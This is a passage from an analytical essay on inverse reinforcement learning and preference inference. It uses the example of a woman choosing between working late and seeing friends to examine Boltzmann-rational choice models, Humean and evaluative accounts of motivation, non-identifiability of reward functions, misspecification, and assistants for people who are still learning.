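The independence of the draws also matters. Suppose Mara can now work late on either of two reports, each as attractive to her as late work was before. The rule gives odds of 4 : 4 : 1 for the first report, the second report and her friends, so her evenings out fall from 20 per cent to 11 per cent. If all she cares about is whether she works or goes out, the second report should make no difference. The prediction fails because whatever attracts her to one report on a given evening would also attract her to the other. Humeans and evaluative theorists would want to correct this mistake about behaviour in the same way.

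### What 80 evenings in 100 reveal

In the Boltzmann-rational model, the odds of one option against another depend only on β and the difference between their rewards. For Mara's first 100 evenings,

exp(β(R(late) − R(friends))) = 80/20 = 4

so

β(R(late) − R(friends)) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

In the second period the figure is −1.39. A hundred evenings give only an imprecise estimate. If the evenings are independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the first figure is about 0.9 to 1.9.

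The data determine only the product of β and the difference in reward. The difference is 1.39 if β is 1, 13.9 if β is 0.1, and 0.139 if β is 10. Mara would work late four evenings in five if she cared a great deal about prestige but chose erratically, and also if she cared only slightly but chose reliably. Observing her in other situations would not help, as long as β is the same throughout, because multiplying every reward by ten and dividing β by ten leaves every prediction unchanged.

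Further choices can reveal the ratios between differences in reward. If Mara picked a weekend in the mountains over an evening with her friends with odds of 16 to 1, the difference in reward would be twice that between working late and seeing friends, since ln 16 is twice ln 4. A researcher could also fix the scale, for example by letting a reward of 1 stand for a gain of £20. β would then measure how reliably Mara picks the larger of two sums, provided that each extra pound matters equally to her. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) mostly leaves out the equivalent of β because rescaling the reward has the same effect as changing it, except when choices are perfectly consistent.

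β on its own is therefore a misleading measure of how rational someone is. The figure of 1.39 measures only how lopsided Mara's choices are, not how strongly she wants prestige or how much better she thinks it is.

### The case for calling these models Humean

Knox and colleagues describe a standard decision problem as consisting of states, actions, the probabilities that actions lead from one state to another, a starting distribution, a discount factor for later rewards and a reward function. Mara can be wrong about how likely late work is to bring promotion, because the problem includes the true probability. But it includes nothing for her reward function to match, so her reward has no truth condition, meaning that nothing about the world would make it correct or incorrect.

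In models of people who are unsure which state they are in, new evidence changes the person's probabilities for the states but not her reward. If Mara discovers that the firm has promised the post to someone else, the expected value of working late falls, but the reward for being promoted stays the same. This is very close to Sinhababu's second thesis, that reasoning can give someone a desire for a means but cannot produce a basic desire. The model treats any behaviour that the reward and beliefs don't explain as noise. If Mara leaves early one evening because she has begun to doubt that prestige is worth it, the model treats her choice the same way it would treat a whim.

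Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that decision theory and Humean accounts both admit only beliefs and desires as reasons for action.

### Does the mathematics imply a psychology?

An IRL researcher could reply that R is just a number that helps to predict behaviour, which is enough for an engineer who wants a car to drive well. The derivation from maximum entropy supports this reply, since its weights do not start out as anyone's desires or judgments. But a researcher who wants to tell Mara what she cares about has to say what R stands for. Skalse and Abate point out that what researchers need from IRL depends on its use. Someone imitating a skill does not need the demonstrator's true intentions, whereas someone trying to understand a person's preferences does.

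Researchers have not settled on an answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find that researchers use "reward" to mean how desirable something is in itself, a biological signal that promotes learning, how useful a state is as a step towards something else, or a marker of goals. "Preference" can likewise mean a disposition to choose one option over another, liking one more, or judging one better all things considered. In the case where Mara stays at her desk while thinking that she would do better to join her friends, she prefers working late in the first sense and going out in the third. Her preference in the second sense depends on which evening she would enjoy more. An R fitted to her behaviour represents her preference in the first sense.

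The formalism can also include evidence about value if the description of the states includes the worth of things, as in the model with *p*. The reward function is still fixed, but Mara can be unsure which state she is in, and so can learn what is worthwhile. The standard models can't represent this learning because they leave worth out of the states, not because their reward is fixed. Humeans can use the enlarged model too.

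### Mistakes in following a reward

The terminology used for the models is another reason to doubt that they are Humean. Researchers call low-reward choices "suboptimal" and β a rationality parameter, and a choice can be suboptimal only by some standard. If people aim at R and sometimes fall short, R might seem to play the role that the good plays in the evaluative account.

Anscombe's shopper shows why this is too quick. When he has butter on his list and buys margarine, his mistake is in what he does. A Boltzmann-rational person can make the same kind of mistake, with R serving as the list. On the evaluative account, the list could also be wrong because butter was not worth buying, and nothing in R represents that. A Humean can therefore call a choice "suboptimal" when it goes against the person's strongest standing desires. If the noise stands for shifting desires or for the observer's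 ignorance, no choice is suboptimal by the person's own standards at the time, and the objection doesn't arise.

### Which answer is better?

The best argument for the evaluative account comes from human feedback, because developers often ask raters which answer is better, which is a request for a judgment. A rater who is tired of reading may want the shorter answer and still judge the longer one better. She can also be wrong, for instance if she picks a confident answer that gives the wrong dose of a medicine. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed alignment papers and found that researchers typically had raters decide which of two responses better met criteria the researchers had chosen.

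It is not obvious what raters are judging when they compare two pieces of behaviour. According to Knox and colleagues, nearly all recent work assumes that they respond to the sum of the rewards within each piece. They proposed instead that raters respond to regret, which measures how far a piece of behaviour falls short of the best available. When actions have certain results,

regret = V\*(start) − (sum of rewards + V\*(end))

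where V\* is the most reward that anyone could still collect from a given state. Suppose a traveller loses 1 point for each step and starts five steps from her goal, so that V\* is −5. In one clip she takes two steps towards the goal, which leaves her three steps away with a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In the other she takes two steps away from it, which leaves her seven steps away with a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both clips contain a total reward of −2, so on the summed-reward model a rater is equally likely to pick either. On the regret model she picks the first with a probability of 98 per cent.

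When outcomes depend on chance, Knox and colleagues adjust the formula so that luck does not affect the regret. Buying a lottery ticket that wins then counts as a bad decision with a good outcome. They suspect that people can express either kind of preference, and that training and interface design affect which kind they express.

To test the two models, the researchers recruited people online and taught them a game in which a van makes deliveries on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep cost 50, with small costs for each move and for roadblocks. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips, and the final data contained 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The researchers scored each model by its average loss, which is lower the more probability the model gave to the subjects' actual answers. The loss was 0.69 for random guessing, 0.62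 for the summed-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model. These losses correspond to a typical (geometric mean) probability of 50, 54 and 57 per cent for a subject's answer.

The regret model predicted the comparisons better, but both models left a lot of the variation unexplained. With enough data, reward functions learned from the comparisons led to near-optimal play under either model, and the regret model achieved this more often with less data. The evidence comes from one simple game with a clear goal. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise the best course of action, which is much less plausible when they compare legal briefs than when they compare a van's routes on a grid.

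The experiment does show that the same answers can support different reward functions, depending on which question the subjects thought they were answering. But their answers were judgments about a standard set by someone else, which they could get wrong, rather than reports of what they wanted. Knox and colleagues had told them what the van was supposed to achieve, tested their understanding and removed the data of anyone who scored poorly. They also removed anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it, reasoning that such a person had misunderstood the task or wasn't paying attention. In a study of people's own desires, that preference might have been a genuine finding.

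So the reply from feedback is right that the data can be evaluative judgments, which the comparison formula can describe. In this experiment, those judgments also had a true value to match. But the formula has no separate term for that value, so if most raters overrate confident answers, the learned reward function will too, just as Mara's lasting overestimate of prestige became part of her reward. Regret does not help, because it changes only how R leads to a comparison.

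### Preferentism

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the dominant approach to AI alignment "preferentist", a term they borrow from the philosophy of welfare. They use it for a cluster of four theses, and think that most approaches assume at least two:

- People's behaviour roughly maximises the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by this standard.
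- An AI system that serves one person should act so as to satisfy that person's preferences.
- An AI system that serves many people should act so as to satisfy their preferences in aggregate.

Only the first of these theses is about motivation, and the Humean account does not imply the others. Michael Smith, for instance, could accept that a reward function describes what moves Mara but deny that an assistant should promote it, because his account of reasons is not Humean. The evaluative account is also compatible with the first thesis, since someone who acts on judgments of value may still behave as if she were maximising a utility function.

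Zhi-Xuan and colleagues challenge the first thesis by proposing models that include the reasons utility functions leave out. They also doubt that people can always rank their options. For example, someone might have to choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better without finding them equally good. If she chose each half the time, the Boltzmann-rational model would give them equal rewards. It would then predict that a small improvement to one option, such as paid moving costs, would make her choose that option more often, but if she cannot compare the two lives, she may be as torn as before.

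Smart and colleagues annotated 94 papers on value alignment to find out what they assume about values. They began with four highly cited papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, sorted these by citation count, and kept those in which values were a central concern. Two of the researchers read each paper using a 13-question rubric, with questions such as whether the paper defines "value", whether it treats values as measurable, and whether it treats them as revealed preferences or as prescribed principles.

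They found that 79 per cent of the papers neither defined nor described what they meant by values, while 90 per cent treated values as measurable. Preferences stood in for values in 82 per cent, while 9 per cent based values on principles. Some form of utility maximisation appeared in 87 per cent, and 53 per cent treated values as static. Several papers also used language models in place of human raters, so those comparisons do not directly record any person's desires or judgments.

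The sample favours these results because all four starting papers are about learning from human preferences or building language assistants, so the papers that cite them are likely to use preferences too. Smart and colleagues do not claim that their sample is complete or that their rubric is an objective survey. They report overall agreement between annotators of around 85 per cent, but the fifteen rates they list average about 70 per cent. The finding about preferences is much more secure than the one about change, because agreement was 85.5 per cent on the question about preferences and principles but only 51 per cent on whether values are static.

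Even the finding about preferences does not show that most alignment researchers are Humeans. The rubric defines preferences as something researchers measure from behavioural decisions, and a rater's judgment that one answer is better fits this definition as well as a desire for that answer does. The survey shows how often researchers use preferences as a proxy for values without defining either.

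### What the formulas fix

The standard models make several assumptions, whatever the researcher using them thinks about motivation. They assume that a single scale ranks all the options, and that the odds of choosing one option over another depend only on β and the difference in their rewards. They also assume that the reward function stays the same while the data accumulate, unless the researcher adds a rule for how it changes. Finally, they use only one reward function, whereas an evaluative theorist would distinguish the value Mara assigns to an evening from the value it actually has.

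The models' use of a single function is convenient for Humeans, who need only one. But that function can represent Mara's judgments as easily as her desires, so using it doesn't make the models Humean. Replacing R with R̂ in the Boltzmann rule leaves every prediction the same. Calling the noise "error" is also an interpretation, since the random-utility derivation works just as well if Mara never makes a mistake.

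Taking a fitted reward function as the goal for an assistant is also only a custom among developers. On the evaluative account, doing so treats R̂ as if it were R\*. A Humean also needs a further premise, either that it is good for Mara to get what she wants or that an assistant should help her get it whether or not it is good for her. The 80 late evenings are evidence for a choice model and for a value of β times the difference in reward, but not for that premise.

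## Why choices alone cannot separate a mistaken judgment from a settled desire

Within a single period of Mara's life, a utility function and a belief about value can give the same predictions about how she spends her evenings. More data alone cannot tell them apart, because an observer has to infer both a person's reward function and the way she turns it into action from the same record of behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without further assumptions, even a complete record leaves the reward function entirely open.

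A person's planner is the way she turns a reward function into behaviour. It includes her reasoning and all her biases, so a choice model describes a planner. A planner and a reward function fit a person if the planner, given that reward function, produces exactly her behaviour. Whatever a person does, any reward function can be paired with a planner so that the two fit her, because the planner can ignore the reward function and output what she actually does.

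The result holds even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so watching Mara for another thousand evenings, or in another job, would not help. IRL researchers already knew of milder ambiguities, such as the scale of the rewards, some of which an observer can resolve by watching an optimal agent in more environments. This ambiguity is also dangerous for an assistant that acts on its guess, because whatever it does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would make its loss at least half the largest possible. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions.

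### Three explanations of 80 late evenings

Mara's choices on the first 100 evenings determine only the product of β and a difference in value, and that product is 1.39. Each explanation below gives the same product, so each predicts that she works late 80 per cent of the time.

| Explanation | Difference that drives her choices (late work minus friends) | β | True difference in value |
|---|---|---|---|
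| Settled desire | 1.39 | 1 | none assumed |
| Reversed reward | −1.39 | −1 | none assumed |
| Mistaken judgment | 1.39 | 1 | −1 |

Mara may have a settled desire for prestige over company and usually act on it, or she may want company more but tend to choose whatever she wants less. For any planner, one can reverse the sign of the reward function, pair it with a planner that pursues the opposite of what it is given, and predict the same behaviour in every situation.

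Mara's judgment is mistaken if, for example, she values an evening of late work at 1.39 more than one with her friends when it is really worth 1 less. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the reward function is the true difference of −1, and her planner adds 2.39 to the value of late work before she chooses. The figure of −1 is arbitrary, because a true difference of 3 would fit her choices equally well if she undervalued late work by 1.61.

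Only the mistaken-judgment explanation includes a true value of late work that Mara's estimate is supposed to match. She can therefore be wrong even when she acts on her estimate, and it makes sense to ask what evidence would show her that late work is worth less than she thinks. But the true value does not affect her choices, so they are evidence about it only if we assume something about how accurate her estimates are.

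Humeans and evaluative theorists can both reject the reversed reward. A Humean who defines desire as a disposition to act can say that someone who knowingly and regularly passes up company for work does not want company more. An evaluative theorist can say that people tend to choose what seems better to them, so β is positive when the model contains their estimates. Neither argument rules out a mistaken judgment, since what seems good to a person may not be good. Many Humeans would still reject that explanation because they think there is nothing a basic desire must match to be correct, and observing more of the person's evenings could not refute them.

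### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both. They found three absurd pairs that are about as short as any pair that fits:

- The person wants nothing, and her planner ignores the reward function and outputs her actual behaviour.
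- She gets a reward of 1 for whatever she actually does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She gets a reward of −1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any pair of planner and reward that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, and these pairs contain little else. A sensible pair must also specify how far her choices fall short of what she wants. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner must specify the size of this effect and of every other bias. Reversing both the planner and the reward in a sensible pair adds only two minus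 signs, so simplicity also cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

Explaining Mara's choices by a mistaken judgment requires an extra number, her error of 2.39, which doesn't improve the predictions. A program that favoured short explanations would therefore infer a settled desire even if she were mistaken.

The argument about simplicity is less conclusive than the first result. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could devise a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, and they argue, but do not prove, that sensible pairs are longer in these. In a note introducing Armstrong's blog post about the result, Rohin Shah adds that the proof does not clearly extend to the complexity penalties that machine-learning researchers use in practice, though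 he suspects that these would fail too.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers need "normative assumptions" about the reward function or the planner, which nobody can learn from observation alone. People must already share some, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. In the comments on Armstrong's post, one reader argued that a few obvious assumptions might be enough. Someone who picks up a knife and makes a sandwich, for example, presumably did not want to stab himself. Armstrong replied that particular reward functions are easy to rule out, but so many remain that finding the sensible one takes much more information. I think Mara's case supports him. Another commenter suggested assuming that people do much better than random at getting what they want. That assumption holds for Mara if she chooses well in most of her life, even though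 she could still be mistaken about prestige.

In another example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong hand at poker and matches Bob's bet. She may want to win money, and think from her cards that she will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confident manner that his hand is better. An observer who could interpret the steps by which she reached her decision could tell which explanation is right. In practice, the observer could also watch her play when she knows what Bob holds. Such a test is harder to design for Mara. The observer would need a situation in which she knows what prestige is worth, and could not recognise one without already having a view about its worth.

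### Which errors the standard models tolerate

In practice, IRL researchers assume a particular planner, or choice model, which will be wrong to some degree. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far a person can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward function becomes unreliable. They assume that a true reward function underlies the behaviour and that the researcher has unlimited data. Their weaker standard requires the inferred reward function to have the same optimal policies as the true one, while their stricter standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

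If a researcher assumes that people behave optimally, any departure from that model removes the guarantee on both standards. With the Boltzmann-rational model, the guarantee holds on the weaker standard if and only if the person takes every action some of the time and the best actions most often. On the stricter standard, the only departure allowed is a different value of β, and the real value must be positive.

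Suppose a model would be reliable if it were correct. One of their lemmas shows that the model tolerates a departure if and only if the person behaves as it predicts for some altered reward function, and the alteration preserves what the standard requires. When Mara makes a lasting evaluative error, she follows the Boltzmann rule with her estimate R̂ in place of the true value R\*. So the model tolerates her error only if R̂ has the same best option as R\*, or the same whole ranking, whichever the standard requires.

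Seeing her friends is truly better for Mara by 1, but she usually works late, so the inferred reward function wrongly ranks late work higher. If late work were truly better by 0.5 and she overrated it by 0.89, her choices would be the same and the inferred order would be right. But the guarantee of a correct order has to hold for every possible true reward function. A person who always overrated late work by 0.89 would get the order wrong whenever seeing friends was truly better by less than 0.89. A constant overestimate is therefore outside even the weaker class, unless the researcher knows in advance that the true difference is never in that range.

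An error can also leave the best option ranked first and still fail the stricter standard. Suppose late work is truly worth 3, seeing friends 2 and staying at home 0, and Mara's only mistake is to value late work at 5. Late work is the best option either way. Alternating between late work and evenings at home is truly worth an average of 1.5 an evening, which is less than seeing friends every time, but Mara's estimates put it at 2.5, which is more. An assistant that could arrange late work only every other evening might then choose the worse plan. Doubling every difference in value would pass the stricter standard, as would overrating every option by the same amount. An error that makes someone usually choose the worse option is always outside the tolerated class.

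Skalse and Abate's later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, for functions that rank all policies identically, to 1. On this scale, an evaluative error that is small compared with the differences at stake causes only a small error in the inferred reward function, but reversing the order of Mara's two evenings gives a distance of 1. Skalse and Abate also found that even a tiny mistake about a person's discount rate, which sets how much less she values later rewards, can lead to a distance of about 0.5. These are worst cases, and researchers could avoid some of them if they knew more about which reward functions were possible.

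The theorems assume a true reward function, R\*, without specifying what makes it true. If R\* represents what Mara wants, she has made no mistake, and both the Boltzmann-rational model of her and the inferred order are correct. If R\* represents what her evenings are worth, the same model is misspecified and the inferred order is backwards.

### Models of biased choosers

Researchers have tried to reduce misspecification by building human biases into the choice model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) infers people's preferences together with biases such as hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that. For example, a reward R that is *d* days away might have a value of R/(1 + *d*). Suppose that a night out has a reward of 4 and would rule out a hike the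 next day with a reward of 6. Ten days before the night out, the hike has the higher value (6/12 = 0.50 against 4/11 = 0.36), but on the night itself, going out does (4 against 6/2 = 3).

A model with this bias can infer that the hike has the higher reward even for someone who keeps missing it. It represents weakness of will in Holton's sense, a failure to act on one's intentions, but does not specify what the person judges best on the night itself. The ignorance in the paper's title covers factual errors. The model does not represent evaluative error, because the rewards of 4 and 6 are fixed and are not estimates of anything, so they cannot be mistaken.

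In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the biases from data. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues learned the choice model and the reward function in separate steps and found serious practical difficulties with this approach. In principle, a learned model could include an evaluative error, like any other systematic error. But to train it on examples of such errors, someone would already have to know what was worthwhile in each example. If the designers instead assume that people are close to rational, the program will tend to treat Mara's lasting error as part of her reward.

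Biases can help an observer infer rewards. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a person who can reach either of two rewards only by risking a fall into a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, and so does not reveal which one it is. An optimist risks the fall to reach the larger reward, and so reveals it. But the observer must model the optimism correctly. Skalse and Abate report that in the same study wrong models of bias led to large errors in the inferred reward, and that these errors shrank as the models improved. This optimism is a factual error, and a researcher can measure it by comparing people's expectations with how often they fall. To measure an evaluative error in the same way, the researcher would need to compare people's estimates of value with the true values.

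Resource-rational models treat apparent irrationality as a sensible use of limited time and attention. They assume that a person maximises her reward minus a penalty for thinking. Armstrong and Mindermann thought this approach could provide useful assumptions about planners, but that it would be extremely difficult in practice and wrongly assumed that people's goals are roughly those of evolution. If a person thinks only about how to obtain a fixed reward, the resulting errors are factual. But working out what an evening is worth also takes effort, and a hasty answer may be wrong, so a resource-rational model could represent some evaluative errors. It would not explain Mara's error if she had thought about prestige for years.

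None of these models describes people who are still learning, which is the subject of *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026).

### Reasons, regret and second thoughts

Observers can also listen to what people say about their choices. But speech is a kind of behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result covers it too, and some planner would have Mara say that she was wrong about prestige whatever her reward function was. To use her words as evidence, an observer has to assume something about them, such as that people usually say what they think. Even that assumption is questionable, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. Humeans and evaluative theorists can both accept the assumption in ordinary cases and still disagree about what Mara's words show.

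If Mara says late one evening that the promotion is worth what she is giving up, she is probably not weak-willed. But her remark does not show whether she has a settled desire or has made a mistaken judgment, because she might say it in either case. If she says two years later that she was wrong, an evaluative theorist can simply believe her. A Humean can reply that she is judging those evenings by her present desires, or that her belief about what prestige is worth changed along with her desire but did not cause the desire to change.

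Mara's feelings about her late evenings may be more revealing. People who lose their taste for sweet wine do not usually regret having drunk it. If she feels the same way about those evenings, her desire has probably just changed. Regret suggests she thinks she fell short of a standard that already applied at the time. But a Humean can explain regret too, because some desires are about a person's whole life. If Mara now wants to have had close friends throughout her thirties, the late evenings frustrate that desire, and she can regret them without having made a mistake.

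People also revise their choices when they think again. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, reversed one of his preferences and wrote that he had corrected an error. He accepted that preferences are subjective and in an important sense cannot be in error, but thought that "in a different, more subtle sense they can be". Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested for such errors in an experiment with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

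The subjects first decided whether they wanted each of six rules from decision theory to make choices for them. Transitivity, for example, would choose A over C for a subject who chose A over B and B over C. The independence of irrelevant alternatives would choose A from A and B for a subject who chose A from A, B and C. To check that people were not agreeing to everything, the researchers also offered the opposite of each rule. Subjects then made 33 choices among lotteries, such as a 20 per cent chance of $10 or a 40 per cent chance of $6, which the researchers had picked to provoke violations of the rules. Finally, whenever a subject's choices conflicted with a rule she had selected, she saw the two side by side and could change her lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or leave the conflict alone. Any of these decisions could determine her payment.

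Subjects selected the rules about 85 per cent of the time and their opposites about 10 per cent. Those who selected a rule violated it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the 468 cases where lottery choices conflicted with a selected rule, subjects changed the choices to fit the rule 47 per cent of the time, dropped the rule 13 per cent of the time and left the conflict alone 37 per cent of the time. When their choices conflicted with an opposite rule they had selected, they changed the choices only 20 per cent of the time and dropped the rule 35 per cent of the time. Because subjects had more information when they revised their choices, Nielsen and Rehbeck infer that many of the original choices were mistakes.

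The figure varied widely between rules. Subjects changed their choices to fit the independence of irrelevant alternatives in 78 per cent of conflicts, but in only 29 per cent of conflicts with the rule of taking a lottery that offers better odds at every prize level. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online follow-up with 500 people, subjects changed their choices to fit a rule about mixing lotteries no more often than to fit its opposite. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the original data and ran a replication with 451 people. They found that people treated only violations of transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives as mistakes. They suggest that people may not recognise violations of more complicated rules even when someone points them out. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) raises a different possibility, that some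 people think their violations are rational and keep them on purpose.

Even the clearest of these results fits both accounts of motivation. The lotteries paid money, and the experiment did not ask anyone to reconsider whether money was worth having. The subjects corrected a conflict between their choices and a rule they had endorsed. A Humean can say that they had not noticed the conflict, which is a factual error, or that they wanted to be consistent. Nielsen and Rehbeck mention a preference for consistency as a possible explanation. A researcher could adapt the design to Mara by asking whether she endorses putting friends before work and then showing her the record of her evenings. If she kept the rule and changed her evenings, an evaluative theorist could say that she had corrected her judgment of what they were worth, while a Humean could say that the record had reminded her of something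 she already wanted.

Asking for advice about what matters can reveal a person's uncertainty about value before she changes her mind. Suppose Mara can consult a retired colleague who held the post. Mara knows the ordinary facts about the post and wants to know whether it is worth having. As in the earlier model, she is 85 per cent sure that an evening of late work is worth 4 rather than nothing, and certain that an evening with her friends is worth 2. For simplicity, suppose she always chooses the option with the higher expected value. Without advice she works late, for an expected value of 0.85 × 4 = 3.4. If her colleague could settle the question, she would work late if the prestige was worth it and see her friends otherwise, for an expected value of 0.85 × 4 + 0.15 × 2 = 3.7. The advice is therefore worth up to 0.3 an evening to her.

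If Mara wanted prestige for its own sake, with a strength of 3.4, she would choose the same evenings but would give up nothing for this advice. An observer who saw her give up time or money for it would have evidence that her reward function was not just a fixed 3.4. If she did not seek the advice, that would show much less, because someone sure of a mistaken judgment has no reason to seek it either. A Humean can again credit Mara with a desire for whatever is most worthwhile, which gives the advice the same value of 0.3. He might also suspect that she really wants to know how she will feel about the post in ten years, which is a question of fact.

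## Inferring rewards from people who are still learning what is worth choosing

Mara worked late on 80 evenings in her first period and 20 in her second, or 100 out of 200. A researcher who pools all 200 evenings and fits the Boltzmann-rational model with one fixed reward function gets

β(R(late) − R(friends)) = ln(100/100) = 0

This estimate implies that Mara does not care how she spends her evenings, but the same calculation gives 1.39 for the first period and −1.39 for the second, so she had opposite preferences in the two periods. An analyst who had the dates of the evenings could detect the problem. A fall in her chance of working late from 80 to 20 per cent halfway through would make the dated record about 5 × 10¹⁶ times as probable as a constant 50 per cent chance would.

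The researcher could let the reward function change between the periods, which suits a Humean who thinks that Mara's basic desires changed. Alternatively, the researcher could suppose that an evening has one true value, R\*, and that Mara's estimate of it, R̂, changed as she learned. Both descriptions fit the 200 evenings equally well. But if R̂ is an estimate, the researcher can ask what Mara learned from and whether her later choices are a better guide to R\* than her earlier ones.

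### Helping someone who does not yet know what she wants

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) presents an early model of this kind. A multi-armed bandit is a standard model of learning by trial and error, named after slot machines. A player chooses repeatedly among several arms, each of which pays out at random around its own average. Her regret is the gap between the best arm's average payout and that of the arm she chose, added up over all her choices. In the assistive version, a person asks for an arm, and a robot pulls either that arm or a different one. She then sees which arm it pulled and what the arm paid. The robot never sees the payouts, so it has to infer them from what she asks for.

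If the person already knows which arm is best and departs from it only at random, the robot can simply pull whichever arm she has requested most often, and its total expected regret stays finite however long they play. Chan and colleagues proved that the same strategy can fail permanently if she is still learning.

Suppose a good evening counts as 1 and a bad one as 0, and Mara knows that half her evenings working late turn out well. She is also curious about a choir. She would enjoy 70 per cent of its rehearsals, but she does not know this. She asks to go, and the first rehearsal is a bad one, which had a 30 per cent chance of happening. Her estimate of the choir falls below one half, so the next week she asks to work late. Her assistant arranges whatever she has requested most often, or most recently if there is a tie, so it arranges late work. She learns nothing about the choir by working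 late, so she keeps asking to do it. The assistant counts each request as further evidence that she prefers late work.

Even without an assistant, Mara would have given up on the choir, because she always picks the option that has looked best so far. The assistant could have helped by having her try the choir a few more times. Chan and colleagues describe a robot that does this by pulling every arm now and then, at a decreasing rate, and otherwise pulling the one the person has requested most. They prove that its average regret shrinks to zero as long as the person requests the arm with the best record more often than any other. Whether an assistant should choose someone's experiences this way is a separate question.

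They show that a person who chooses worse alone can be easier to help. Someone who follows the rule "win-stay, lose-shift" repeats her last choice if it paid 1 and switches to another at random if it paid 0. Alone, she does badly because she abandons even the best arm whenever it pays 0. But a robot can infer from each of her requests whether the previous arm paid out. It therefore has all the information of a player who saw the payouts, and can use the best possible strategy.

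In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, a win-stay, lose-shift learner with a trained robot had an average regret of 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best unassisted learner. The robot raised the win-stay, lose-shift learner's total reward by 3.75 when its designers had trained it on her learning rule, but lowered it by 1.97 when they had trained it to assume that she already knew the best arm. A learner who picked the arm with the best record 90 per cent of the time and otherwise chose at random gained 2.13 in the first case and lost 3.95 in the second. Training the robot on the wrong learning rule could also do harm. Chan and colleagues tested only simulated learners with simple rules, and acknowledge that real people may learn differently.

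### What a change of behaviour reveals

Learning can make a person's reward function easier to infer. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, give the example of a person choosing between two actions, one of which usually leads to an apple and the other to a banana. If the outcomes are instead completely random, someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either action, so her choices reveal nothing about which fruit she likes. A learner who doesn't know this and gets an apple tends to repeat the action if she likes apples and switch if she doesn't. If she would repeat it 80 per cent of the time after a fruit she likes and 20 per cent after one she doesn't, a single repetition raises an observer's probability that she likes apples from 50 to 80 per cent.

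Giles and Chan also constructed four reward functions that an observer could never tell apart by watching a fully informed Boltzmann-rational person, because all four lead to exactly the same behaviour. But when a simulated learner with a β of 5 made 500 attempts at the task, the observer became almost certain of the right one. Giles and Chan had told the observer which learning rule the learner followed, so this is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone does not determine the reward function.

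In a five-by-five grid with two rewarding squares and a hole, Giles and Chan found that learners revealed more about the rewards than informed demonstrators when choices were erratic (β = 2), but less when choices were reliable (β = 10). The observer initially gave each of 25 possible reward functions a probability of 4 per cent. When the observer wrongly assumed that a learner was fully informed, the probability of the true reward function was still barely above 4 per cent after 181 attempts. An observer who knew that the person was learning, but had some details of the learning rule wrong, usually did much better.

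The mistaken observer did worst with the earliest attempts, before the learner had settled down. Giles and Chan take this to support the common practice of letting people practise a task before researchers record them. The same reasoning might lead a researcher to discard Mara's first 100 evenings as practice. That would be sensible if she was finding out what her evenings were worth. But if her desires changed instead, the first 100 evenings are as good a record of what she wanted then as the second 100 are of what she wants now.

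### Estimates that converge on the truth

Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the most general treatment so far. In their model, a learner chooses repeatedly and receives the true reward R\* of each action she takes. A predictor sees only her actions and produces its own reward function at every step. They ask how fast the predictor's total error grows. If this error grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average error per step shrinks towards zero.

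They consider two models of the learner. A no-regret learner can follow any rule whose average regret per step shrinks to zero. A Boltzmann learner chooses by the usual formula, but with her current estimate, R̂ₜ, in place of the true reward.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that her estimates converge on the true rewards. They define the error at each step as the largest gap between R̂ₜ and R\* across all actions, and require the sum of these errors up to time T to grow no faster than T raised to some power below 1, such as √T.

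The two models describe different people. Suppose that time with friends is better for Mara by 1.39, that β is 1, and that her estimate in the second period is correct. She still works late one evening in five, so she loses an average of 0.28 in reward per evening, however long she continues. She is therefore a Boltzmann learner who has finished learning, but not a no-regret learner.

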